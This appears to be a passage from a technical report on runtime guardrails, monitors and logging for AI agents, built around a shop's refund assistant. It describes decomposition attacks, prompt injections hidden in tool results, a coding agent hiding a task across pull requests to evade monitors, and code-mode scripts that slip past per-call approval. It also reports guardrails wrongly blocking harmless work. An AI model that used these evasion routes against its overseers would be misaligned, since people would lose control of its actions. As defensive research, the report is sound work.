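The refund ledger needs to record only refunds, but other rules depend on steps that no guardrail would block. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes an agent that reads a sensitive document and then messages an outside recipient. The agent has permission for both actions, but together they can leak the document. Another example is a rule that an agent with one customer's records may not retrieve another's in the same session. The refund assistant's first `read_order` call wouldn't break this rule, but a guardrail would have to record it to recognise a later call for another customer's order as a violation.

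Tallam therefore separates mediation, which means observing a step and evaluating the rules, from enforcement, which means blocking or changing the step. The proposed monitor observes seven points in the agent's cycle, from forming a plan to writing the audit record, and lets most steps through. According to Tallam, each observation is useful because it adds to the state that later decisions use. A monitor placed only where it might block something would lack the state gathered at the other points.

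This reasoning holds for any rule about a sequence, since enforcing one requires a record of the earlier steps. It doesn't show that a monitor must observe everything. The rule about two customers' records needs only the `read_order` calls, and the refund limit needs only the refunds. Observing more is useful mainly for rules the shop hasn't written yet, and an ordinary log may be enough for developing those.

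Tallam also claims that a monitor limited to enforcement points has the same overhead per decision, but a monitor at seven points makes more decisions and keeps more data, which raises privacy questions. Supporting undo adds further overhead because the system has to save the agent's state before each action, and that state grows with the length of the conversation. Tallam's decision engine takes only a few microseconds per decision, but Tallam hasn't tested the whole architecture on a live agent benchmark and argues for its main properties without formally proving them.

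The design also deals with the sub-agent's separate identity. Existing authorization systems usually consider a single caller, often the most recent one. Tallam's monitor receives the whole chain of delegation, for example from the customer to the main loop to the fraud-checking sub-agent. Each link *i* has a set of permissions *Kᵢ*, and the next link may not have any permission that the previous one lacks:

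*Kᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Kᵢ*

The first link in the chain is a good key for the ledger because it stays the same however many sub-agents join. The subset rule alone can't enforce the refund limit. If the main loop may refund up to £200 and passes that permission to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permissions are still a subset of the main loop's, but together the two can refund £400. The agents therefore need a shared total, which Tallam's design could keep in its session state.

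### The case for stateless rules

A stateless rule is easy to test because it always gives the same answer to the same request. For the £100 limit, a developer can try £99, £100 and £101. Tests of the ledger have to cover whole sequences, because the right answer to a £90 request depends on the earlier refunds, whether any of them failed, and whose session they belonged to. The ledger also introduces new faults. If the guardrail keeps its totals in memory, restarting the program resets them to zero.

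Taneja and Weber kept the first stage of their check stateless so that an auditor can repeat its decisions. This stage uses only the text of a command to sort it into one of 33 classes by its likely consequences. When they classified 200 commands in two installations with different histories, each command got the same class in both. They concede that a check on single commands can't detect a property that exists only across several commands, and that better patterns wouldn't change this.

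Their product does keep state in its second stage, which decides when an agent may stop asking for permission. This stage counts how often a person has approved a class of action on a given resource. Taneja and Weber show that ten approvals without a problem are weak evidence of reliability. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of ten good results in a row is (1 − *r*)¹⁰, which is still 5% when *r* is 25.9%. Ten good refunds therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that a quarter of refunds are bad. The design confines the approval history to the second stage, so developers can test the classifier without that history.

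A stateful decision can be repeatable too if the log includes the state behind it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a control plane, a separate service that checks each action the model proposes against the actual state of the system and the organisation's policy. Its log records the proposal, the decision, the resulting action and a fingerprint of the data used in the decision. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so later edits can be detected. In the refund assistant, an entry such as "£90 requested, £180 already refunded, limit £200, refused" would let an auditor check the decision without rerunning the conversation.

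He and Yu measured a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds in their prototype for managing cloud servers. They guarantee exact replay only if every change to the system goes through the control plane. If an employee issues a refund on the payment provider's website, a ledger inside the guardrail will miss it and have the wrong total.

The shop could use a simpler design that checks the actual state. Before each payment, the guardrail would add up the customer's refunds in the shop's payment records instead of keeping a separate ledger. The total would include the sub-agent's refunds under any session identifier, and employees' refunds if the provider reports them to the shop. The guardrail would still have to count payments in progress, or two simultaneous requests could both pass.

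### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A guardrail can't detect some harmful plans by keeping a total. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Developers can use a second language model to monitor for these attacks, but they have to decide how much of the conversation to give it.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent conversations, some containing decomposition attacks and others containing prompt injections hidden in tool results. Each monitor gives suspicion scores and raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold. The researchers allowed only thresholds that raised alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs.

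They also measured timing. In one run, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the stolen passwords, and mails them to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at either message counts as timely. An alarm at message 1 is too early, because the agent hasn't done anything harmful, and an alarm at message 71 is too late.

The monitors in the following results use Gemma 4 26B. A monitor's alarm and timing figures may come from different thresholds.

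| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition: alarm raised | Decomposition: timely alarm | Injection: alarm raised | Injection: timely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| All messages so far | The intent of the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| All messages so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
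| Quotes that a model selects from the messages so far | The quotes | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

For decomposition attacks, reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from about 22% to about 4–7%. The single-message monitor still did fairly well, probably in part because the agent in many runs took a clearly harmful step before the attack was complete. A series of four £90 refunds contains no clearly harmful step, so a single-message monitor would probably do worse on it.

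More history didn't help when the monitor judged the wrong thing. On injections, the monitor that judged the overall intent scored 0.52, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When told to judge the agent's current action from the same messages, it scored 0.985. The harmless runs in this part of the benchmark also contain an attacker's instruction, which the agent refuses, so a monitor can't tell them from harmful runs by looking for malicious text.

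Keeping a running record of suspicious signs can help a monitor catch what it would miss with a longer history alone. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Monitors that just received more history missed the task, and the only monitor that caught it tracked suspicious signs as they built up.

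Most badly timed alarms on decomposition attacks came too early, often during preparation for the harmful step. Accepting alarms up to four messages early raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. Whether an early alarm is a fault depends on how the shop responds, since it might justify asking an employee to watch the conversation but not ending it.

Researchers also define timeliness differently. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts the unsafe runs in which the first intervention comes strictly before the first hazardous step. This measure would count an alarm one message before that step as a success, while Pramod and colleagues would count it as too early, so the two sets of timing scores aren't comparable.

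The monitors also raised alarms when no harm had happened. The benchmark contains copies of harmful runs in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies.

One model wrote all of the benchmark's agent messages and tool results beyond the original seeds, and language models labelled where the harm began in the decomposition attacks. When two models labelled the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The researchers also picked the thresholds using the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the timing scores for decomposition attacks by about 12 percentage points on average.

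A monitor that is good at judging complete runs may be worse at judging the next action. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG, a specialised guardrail model, judged whole runs better than the general model it was built from but judged single steps worse. StepGuard's own model, trained to judge steps, was 83.0% accurate on whole runs and 84.8% accurate on steps. A shop that wants a guardrail to stop refunds should therefore ask the vendor for single-step results as well as whole-run results.

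### Do complete traces explain a failure?

Finding the cause of a failed run is difficult even when an engineer can read all of it, including what happened after the mistake. The Who&When benchmark, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the decisive errors, defined as the earliest mistake in a run whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first judgments.

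Language models did much worse at this task. The best results in the study were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in a run, and choosing any of its steps counts as correct (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which recorded the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that, for this reason, developers can't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. The query rewriter that turned "broken on arrival" into "arrival" is an example, because its output looks like an ordinary search query unless the developer can also see the input.

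Chen and colleagues built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. Software between the agents and their models recorded every request and response. The benchmark also includes tool results, the agents' settings and a working copy of each system. The table shows the results for an agent that searches the trace for the cause of each failure.

| What the method receives | Correct agent | Correct step |
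|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete trace, and the ability to rerun the system from a chosen step | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Recording the inputs and settings nearly doubled accuracy at picking the right step, while rerunning the system added only three percentage points. *ReCast* (2026) reports that 175 of these runs have an average of 25 steps to choose from, so 30% accuracy is far better than guessing. But the method still picks the wrong step more than two times out of three, even though it is given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy was 26.1% with a complete trace and 27.6% with reruns.

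*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures on the original Who&When logs, without giving the method the correct answers. The method starts where the failure becomes visible and works backward through the steps whose information led there. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which of at most four candidate steps, if repaired, would have prevented the failure.

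| Who&When logs | Number of runs | Correct agent | Correct step | Previous best for steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a hand-built system | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% | 29.3% |
| From automatically generated systems | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 45.6% |

The improvement for the hand-built system is about two more runs out of 58, so it could easily be due to chance. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o. With three newer open-weight models, step accuracy on the generated systems fell to about 40%.

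A complete trace may also support more than one explanation of a failure. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with MP-Bench, a benchmark in which experts label failures from several perspectives and give their reasons.

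The same ambiguity applies to the refund that the summariser caused by leaving out the customer's agreement to take a replacement kettle. Suppose the shop had also told the fraud-checking sub-agent to look for replacements before each refund, and the sub-agent had failed to do so. The summariser is to blame under Who&When's definition, because its mistake came first, but the sub-agent is to blame under TraceElephant's, because the shop could still have avoided the loss if the sub-agent had done its job. An engineer might reasonably fix both, but if the refund function had checked for replacement orders, it would have prevented the payment whichever was to blame.

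## What does checking every call cost, and what new risks does it bring?

Checking every model call adds dozens of steps to a run, while looking up replacement orders before each payment adds only one. Each check takes time and can stop a customer who has done nothing wrong. Sending all calls through one gateway also puts a team's prompts, responses and provider keys in one place.

### Twenty-four checks in one run

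Suppose a complicated refund takes 12 model calls, each of which needs the result of the one before. A guardrail checks every prompt before the call and every response after it, which makes 24 checks. At 150 milliseconds (ms) per check, the customer waits an extra

24 × 0.15 s = 3.6 s.

Each check can also raise a false alarm. If a check wrongly objects to harmless text with probability *f*, and the checks are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

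1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 24, the checks would interrupt about 21% of harmless runs. To keep that share to 5% or less, the shop would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per check.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because each prompt in an agent loop repeats most of the previous one. A customer who writes that her kettle "nearly killed" her may set off the same check 12 times. The guardrail would interrupt 1% of harmless runs if every affected run set off all 24 checks, and 24% if no run set off more than one. The shop therefore has to measure false alarms per run as well as per check.

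Most alarms will be false if fraud is rare. If ten of 10,000 runs are fraudulent, a 21% false-alarm rate means about 2,100 false alarms. Even if the guardrail catches all ten frauds, fewer than one in 200 flagged runs will be fraudulent. An employee who reviews them may soon start approving refunds without reading the details.

### Measured delays and false alarms

The delay a check adds depends mostly on whether it runs a model and how much text that model writes. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed pattern matching that finds and removes sensitive text. *AgentRedBench* (2026) timed a small classifier that reads tool results on an ordinary processor, and *RealGuard* (2026) timed guard models of three sizes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the model Uber uses to check its customer-facing agents. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared several checks on agents'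 tool use, including one much slower than its own.

| Check | Time per check | 24 checks in a row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 0.24 ms | 0.006 s | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Classifier with 142 million parameters | 39 ms | 0.9 s | *AgentRedBench* |
| Guard models with 1–8 billion parameters, short verdict | 29–68 ms | 0.7–1.6 s | *RealGuard* |
| Readable explanation, in addition to the verdict | 218–245 ms | 5.2–5.9 s | *RealGuard* |
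| Uber's guard model | 95 ms | 2.3 s | Pal and colleagues |
| Slow competitor | 1.35 s | 32 s | *AgentTrust* |

These times come from different machines, so they give only orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the checks. They are also typical values, and a long run will probably include an unusually slow check. With 24 independent checks, the chance that at least one is slower than the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. For the small classifier, the 95th percentile was 72 ms, nearly twice the median.

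Uber required checks to take less than 100 ms. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet this limit consistently because of network and serving delays, so Uber runs an open-weight model on its own servers. In a test on one production agent, the chosen model approved 99–100% of harmless requests. A smaller model was slightly faster, at 81 ms, but approved only 49–67% of them.

On a benchmark that Pal and colleagues built themselves, the guardrail wrongly blocked about 3.7% of harmless messages. Uber checks only the user's message and the agent's final response, so at that rate about 7% of harmless exchanges would trigger at least one false alarm. With 24 checks, 60% would.

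A low false-alarm rate alone can be misleading. In the *AgentTrust* comparison, a list of 50 handwritten patterns raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked. A check built with NeMo Guardrails and a custom prompt blocked 96.2% of safe actions, including routine commands such as `git status`. The paper's own system had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and missed 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked, but its developers ran the comparison.

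Small tests can also understate the false-alarm rate. The classifier in *AgentRedBench* flagged none of 110 harmless tool results, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%. A run with 12 model calls might have 11 tool results between them. At a 2.7% rate, 26% of harmless runs would have at least one false alarm.

### What happens to the task

The position of a check affects its false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that act in a physical or simulated space. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks at the perception stage and 18.4% at the planning stage. Task completion fell as false alarms rose, from 61.9% of safe tasks with no guardrail to 59.2% with Llama Guard at the perception stage and 45.2% with another guard model that raised false alarms on 26.8% of tasks.

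Runs with a planning-stage version of Llama Guard took 0.91 times as long as runs without it. A likely explanation is that it ended many runs early. A team that measures only average running time could mistake the shorter runs for efficiency.

*StepGuard* reports that its guard model reduced the number of legitimate tasks agents completed, by an amount that varied by benchmark. Success on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two prompt-injection benchmarks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Training can improve the balance between completing tasks and blocking attacks. A method that gave more weight to whichever kind of action the model judged less accurately raised task success on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7%, while successful attacks rose from 0.9%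 to 1.2%.

Even a correct alarm can prevent useful work. In tests of guardrails for coding agents, *AgentGuard* (2026) reports 129 runs that became safer and 55 in which the agent left harmless work unfinished; some runs were in both groups. If the refund assistant stops altogether after a guardrail rejects one refund, it may also fail to tell the customer where to return the kettle. The harness can reduce this loss by sending the model a message that identifies the refused action and letting the run continue.

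### Getting some of the time back

The shop can reduce the 3.6 seconds in several ways, but most of them weaken the protection.

| Arrangement | Added time | Harmless runs interrupted | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 checks in sequence | 3.6 s | 21% | |
| Input checks run alongside the model | 1.8 s | 21% | Changing a prompt before the model receives it |
| A 5 ms filter sends 10% of texts to the full check | 0.5 s | 2–21% | Attacks that the filter clears |
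| Checks only on the refund request and the final reply | 0.3 s | 2% | Protection at the other steps |

Running the input checks alongside the model adds no delay if each model call takes longer than 150 ms. The output checks still add 1.8 seconds, because the harness must wait for them before it acts. The number of false alarms stays the same, and the shop pays for model calls whose answers it discards.

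A filter saves time only if it settles most cases. If it takes *t*₁ and passes a share *q* of texts to a slower check that takes *t*₂, the average time is

*t*₁ + *q* × *t*₂.

With *t*₁ = 5 ms, *q* = 10% and *t*₂ = 150 ms, this is 20 ms. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), the first model sent the second every case it would have blocked, about 59% of the English cases and 65% of the Chinese ones. The test data included attacks, so ordinary traffic might need the second model less often. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) calls a model judge only when its earlier layers have not decided.

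The filter must be good at recognising harmless text, so the list of 50 patterns would be a poor choice. It would clear 88% of the actions that the full check ought to examine, and is more useful for quickly blocking a few obvious cases. False alarms may not fall much, because the 10% of texts that the filter flags as suspicious may be the same ones that the full check tends to get wrong. The table therefore gives a range.

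Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes criteria for choosing which rules to enforce during a run. A rule is a good candidate if it is precise, the harm from breaking it is hard to undo, and the facts needed to check it are available before the agent acts. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a rule requiring human approval for orders above €5,000 meets these criteria, but a rule requiring fair supplier rankings does not and is better checked in periodic audits. By these criteria, the shop should check refund amounts before payment and could review the assistant's tone the next day.

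With selective checking, nothing would stop an instruction hidden in an order's delivery notes from reaching the model at an unchecked step, though the refund limit would still apply. But Koch also warns that people will bypass safety measures that make a system unusable. If a programmer calls the provider directly to avoid a 3.6-second delay, that call is neither checked nor logged.

### Text the customer has already read

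The customer sees only the final reply, so if the harness holds any of the other 11 responses, she notices at most a delay. Holding the final reply is more noticeable, because if the model takes five seconds to write it, checking the complete text leaves her with an empty screen for more than five seconds. Streaming would show her the first words almost at once, but the shop can't withhold text she has already read, and if it deletes a promise of a free replacement from the screen, she may already have a screenshot.

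Checking each sentence before showing it is a compromise. The first sentence appears early, and the customer never sees a sentence that the check rejects. But a ten-sentence reply needs ten checks, and if each has a 1% false alarm rate, about 10% of harmless replies of that length would trigger a false alarm. Each check also has less context, so "We will refund you in full" may look like an unauthorised promise until the next sentence adds "once we receive the kettle". The shop could stream general answers about delivery times and hold replies that mention money for a full check.

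### When the check is down

A guardrail that fails closed refuses requests when it can't run, and one that fails open lets them through unchecked. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If the refund assistant's guardrail fails closed, the assistant can't help anyone during those hours. If it fails open, a customer who notices the outage can ask for refunds that no guardrail will check, and an attacker may try to cause an outage to do the same.

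The shop can choose how to handle a failed check at each call site. When the check on the query rewriter fails, `search` can use the customer's original words. When the check on `issue_refund` fails, the harness can hold the request and tell the customer that an employee will look at it tomorrow. A delay usually does less harm than a mistaken refund, because the payment is hard to reverse.

A gateway that alone holds the provider's keys can't fail open as a whole, because if it stops, the call sites have no other key and the firewall blocks direct connections. The team can keep an emergency key elsewhere, but that key creates a permanent route around the gateway. A second copy of the gateway with the same rules avoids this problem but needs more maintenance. Sobolik advises testing a backup model against a minimum quality before relying on it, and a backup guardrail should be tested the same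 way.

Slow checks force the same choice, because the harness needs a time limit and a check that exceeds it returns no verdict. If 1% of checks time out independently and the guardrail fails closed, timeouts interrupt 21% of runs with 24 checks each, even if every completed verdict is correct.

### The compromise of LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, on PyPI, the public Python package index. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared to contain code for stealing credentials. The code searched for cloud and database credentials, other secrets, and environment variables, where many programs keep their model providers' keys. It sent what it found to a domain that did not belong to the project.

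According to the notice, the package was online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March, but anyone who installed it before 16:00 UTC should check their systems. heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that the packages were available for several hours. It also cites the security company Snyk's estimate that LiteLLM is downloaded 3.4 million times a day.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner the project used to build its releases. The project paused releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials, and published a clean version from a rebuilt release system on 30 March.

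The gateway's official container image was not affected, because it specifies the exact version of each package it installs. But some people who had never set up a gateway were at risk. Agent frameworks and other packages can install LiteLLM automatically as a dependency, and those that did not specify an exact version could have installed a malicious one. According to the notice, affected users should replace every credential on the machine.

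### Gateways run by strangers

A team can also reach models through someone else's gateway, often called a router or relay, whose operator can read and change everything that passes through. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers from online marketplaces and public communities. Nine inserted malicious code into responses, and 17 used decoy cloud credentials the researchers had sent through them. One took cryptocurrency using a key the researchers had planted.

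Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found less alarming behavior at 20 services that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They found no confirmed malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. But four services returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official provider for the same request. At one service, the researchers could confirm that the extra tokens were on the bill.

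The studies' findings are compatible. The studies sampled different services, and Wu and colleagues sent harmless, separate requests, which may not trigger an attack aimed at working agents. Wu and colleagues also did not test whether the services stored messages or misused keys, which would not be visible in a response.

A company that buys model access through an intermediary can check its own log only against the intermediary's figures, because it gets no usage report from the model provider. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* says that a request may pass through several routers, while the customer knows only the first.

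Liu and colleagues tested three client-side defenses: a gate that fails closed, screening for unusual responses, and a log that nobody can rewrite. These can stop or record a suspicious tool call, but Help Net Security points out that they can't establish whether the model wrote it. Providers don't sign their responses in a way that lets the client detect changes.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router in an enclave, a part of a computer sealed off even from its operator. The client sends a request only after verifying which software the enclave runs. This design forwards everything unchanged, so it protects the messages but couldn't also mask card numbers.

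### Keys in one place or many

Without a gateway, each service needs its own copy of a provider's key. If seven services hold one key each, and each has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 7%. If a gateway holds all seven keys and also has a 1% chance of a leak, leaks are rarer, but each one exposes every key. The expected number of leaked keys is 0.07 a year in both cases.

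Keys are therefore safer in the gateway only if the team protects the gateway better than it would protect seven separate services, or limits the damage from a leak faster. Virtual keys help limit the damage. In an experiment, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens.

Leaked conversations are harder to deal with than leaked keys, which the shop can replace in minutes. A conversation may include a customer's address or her account of an injury, and the shop can't make those private again. If the gateway logs full prompts and responses, a break-in exposes every conversation the shop has kept.

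### Logs as sensitive data

Logs of model calls can contain sensitive data. Customers type personal details into chats, tools add order histories, and coding agents accidentally send passwords and keys to models. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and the traffic those routers received from 440 Codex sessions exposed 99 credentials. An ordinary log of those sessions would have contained the same credentials.

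It is safest to remove sensitive data before the log entry reaches the disk, because backups and other systems may copy it from there. Pattern matching adds a fraction of a millisecond and works well for card numbers and for keys with a fixed format, but it won't detect a sentence about a customer's illness. The shop can replace each card number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same card always produces the same code, so an engineer can find repeated refunds to one card without seeing its number.

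Different people need different parts of the log. Engineers can investigate most delays with times, model names and token counts, and could request access to the text for a particular incident. The system should record every access to that text, whether by a person or a program. For example, the nightly script that grades conversations reads their full text from the log and sends it to a model provider a second time.

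Sampling reduces the amount of text the shop has to protect. The shop should sample whole runs, because a log that keeps each model call with a probability of 5% will almost never contain all nine calls of the kettle conversation. Even then, if the shop keeps 5% of runs, it has an 86% chance of missing every occurrence of a fault that happens three times in a month. The shop could therefore keep the text of every run with a refund or an error, and a small sample of the rest.

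Refund decisions need a complete record, but that record can be short. For approvals of large purchases, Koch lists the approval, the requester's identity and the time. The shop could keep such entries for years in case of disputes and delete the conversations after a month. Zero data retention terms with a model provider do not cover the shop's own logs, so a shop that signs such terms but keeps every prompt in its own gateway has moved the risk from the provider to itself.

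### The EU's record-keeping duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. Other articles require the companies that provide or use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise.

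These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, but an agent that the same shop used to screen job applicants would be. Article 12 requires event logging but does not expressly require logs to include the full text of every prompt. For a recruitment agent, the shop would have to decide which events it needs to explain a rejection, and protect applicants' data for as long as it keeps it.

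## Does a more observable architecture make an agent less capable?

A team can choose a design that is easier to log and guard instead of adding checks to an existing agent, though the agent may lose some abilities. Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty, and an employee gives the refund assistant a list of 40 orders and asks it to refund what each buyer paid. The assistant has to read each order to find the price and then issue the refund. Four common designs would do this in different ways.

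| Design | How it handles the orders | Model calls | Refunds requested in a model response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent loop | One model reads and refunds the orders one by one | 81 | 40 |
| Several agents | The main loop gives ten orders to each of four sub-agents | 89 | 40, spread over four conversations |
| Code mode | The model writes a script that reads and refunds all the orders | 2 | None, only the script |
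| Recursive design | The script also asks a model, for each order, whether the buyer has already had a replacement | 42 | None, only the script |

The counts assume one tool call per response. The single loop is the easiest to observe, because each refund appears in a model response before it happens and all the responses belong to one conversation. It is also slow and uses many tokens. Each model call resends the whole conversation, so if every step adds 300 tokens, the 81 calls process about 970,000 input tokens in total.

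### One agent or several

With four sub-agents, an engineer has to read five conversations to follow the refunds, and a limit on total refunds works only if all the agents share a ledger. A team might accept this if several agents did much better work than one, but controlled comparisons show little evidence that they do.

Systems with several agents often use more tokens, which can improve results by itself. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controls for this by giving both sides the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. It compares one agent with five multi-agent designs, including debate and division into subtasks, on questions that require several facts. In three model families, the single agent did as well or better, except when its use of its context had been degraded beyond a certain point.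 Several agents may therefore still help when one conversation has become too long or muddled.

*PACE* (2026) reviews similar comparisons. In one, Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of tool-using agents on six benchmarks. Adding agents helped less as the model's baseline performance rose, and it hurt performance above a baseline of about 45%. Another study in the review found that seeking a consensus among agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, with no gain in accuracy.

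*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) directly compares single-agent and multi-agent tool use on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. The multi-agent setup divides the tools among two to four sub-agents, and another agent assigns them work. Average success across five models was 71.0% with one agent and 71.7% with several, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These studies measure correct answers and completed tasks, but a team may want several agents for other reasons. Four sub-agents working at once could finish the kettle refunds in about a quarter of the time, and the payments team can give its own agent permissions that the main loop lacks. Still, a team that keeps a single loop for a simpler log probably loses little accuracy.

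### What code mode saves

In code mode, the model writes a script that calls the tools, and the harness runs the script. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) explains why this can use far fewer tokens than an ordinary loop. Most harnesses put the description of every tool into the prompt, which can take hundreds of thousands of tokens if there are thousands of tools. In an ordinary loop, tool results also pass through the model, even when the model only copies them from one tool to another. If an agent fetches the transcript of a two-hour meeting and attaches it to a customer's record, the text passes through the model twice, which may add 50,000 tokens.

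With code mode, the harness can present the tools as files of code. The model opens only the files it needs, then writes a script that moves data directly between tools. In Anthropic's example, loading only the necessary tool descriptions reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. A script can also filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet and print five rows for the model. Anthropic gives no task scores, so the example is evidence of lower token use but not of better task performance.

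Code mode also has a privacy benefit, because intermediate results stay in the environment where the script runs. Unless the script prints them, the buyers' addresses in the 40 orders don't reach the model provider or a gateway's log of model calls. That log would contain the script and a message that it had finished, but no prices.

### One approval for forty refunds

The script for the faulty kettles might be very short.

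```
for order in orders:
    details = read_order(order)
    issue_refund(order, details.price)
print("All refunds issued")
```

An approval step that reviews the model's tool calls receives a single proposal to run this script. If the reviewer approves it and each kettle cost £38, the shop pays out £1,520. The reviewer can't check the amounts, because the script looks them up only when it runs. If the script also looked up which orders contained a faulty kettle, the same code could refund 40 buyers or 400.

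Limiting the number of turns in a run wouldn't stop the refunds either. OpenAI defines a turn in its sandbox agents as one model step, and some work can continue inside the sandbox without using another turn. An agent limited to ten turns could therefore issue all 40 refunds in its first turn.

This already affects the Inspect bridge, which by default runs a tool outside the sandbox only if the model proposed the call. According to UK AISI, the coding agent Codex CLI uses code mode for most current GPT models. In this mode, the model writes JavaScript for a tool named `exec`, and the script calls the other tools. The model has proposed only the `exec` call, so the bridge can't match the script's calls to any the model proposed, and it denies them all.

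The bridge logs advice on which setting to change, once for each tool, but it doesn't detect code mode or mark the test as failed. An evaluator who overlooks this message could conclude that a model is bad at using the tools, when the bridge had rejected every attempt.

The evaluator lets the calls through by setting `require_proposal=False` for each server whose tools the agent uses. Inspect then runs the inner calls, records each one, and labels it as exempt from matching. But approval policies review only the `exec` call that contains the script. The bridge also can't distinguish a call made by the script from any other call the model didn't propose.

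In code mode, the evaluator therefore still gets a record of every call to a tool that Inspect runs, but nobody gets to approve the individual calls. The record may contain small errors, because an inner call can take the identifier of a waiting proposal that has the same arguments.

### A check on each inner call

The shop can restore this control by checking each call as it leaves the script. The script runs in a sandbox without the payment provider's key or a network connection. Its `issue_refund` function only sends a request to a service outside the sandbox, which checks the refund and makes the payment.

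```
# runs outside the sandbox
def handle_refund(run_id, order, amount):
    check(run_id, order, amount)     # limits, duplicates, approvals
    return payment_provider.refund(order, amount)
```

The harness supplies `run_id`, as it does the session identifier for the refund ledger. It can also pass on the trace context, so that all 40 refunds appear under the `exec` call in the trace. Anthropic already has a harness component on this route that intercepts data passing between tools and replaces personal details with placeholders before the model can read them. Anthropic suggests that developers could use the same component to enforce fixed rules about where data may go.

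The delay depends on the kind of check. Khan measured about a millisecond for a simple gate, so 40 such checks add about 0.04 seconds. With a guard model that takes 150 milliseconds, 40 checks add 6 seconds, and checking the prompts and responses of the two model calls adds another 0.6 seconds. Using the same model to check every prompt and response in the single loop would add 24.3 seconds, so code mode is still faster even with a check on each refund.

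Human approval is harder to fit in. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each refund, the script takes at least 20 minutes. It would be better to show the employee one list of all the orders, their amounts and the total. The script above can't produce this list because it waits for each refund to finish before requesting the next. The shop would have to offer a different tool, `issue_refunds`, that accepts the whole list and pays nothing until somebody approves it.

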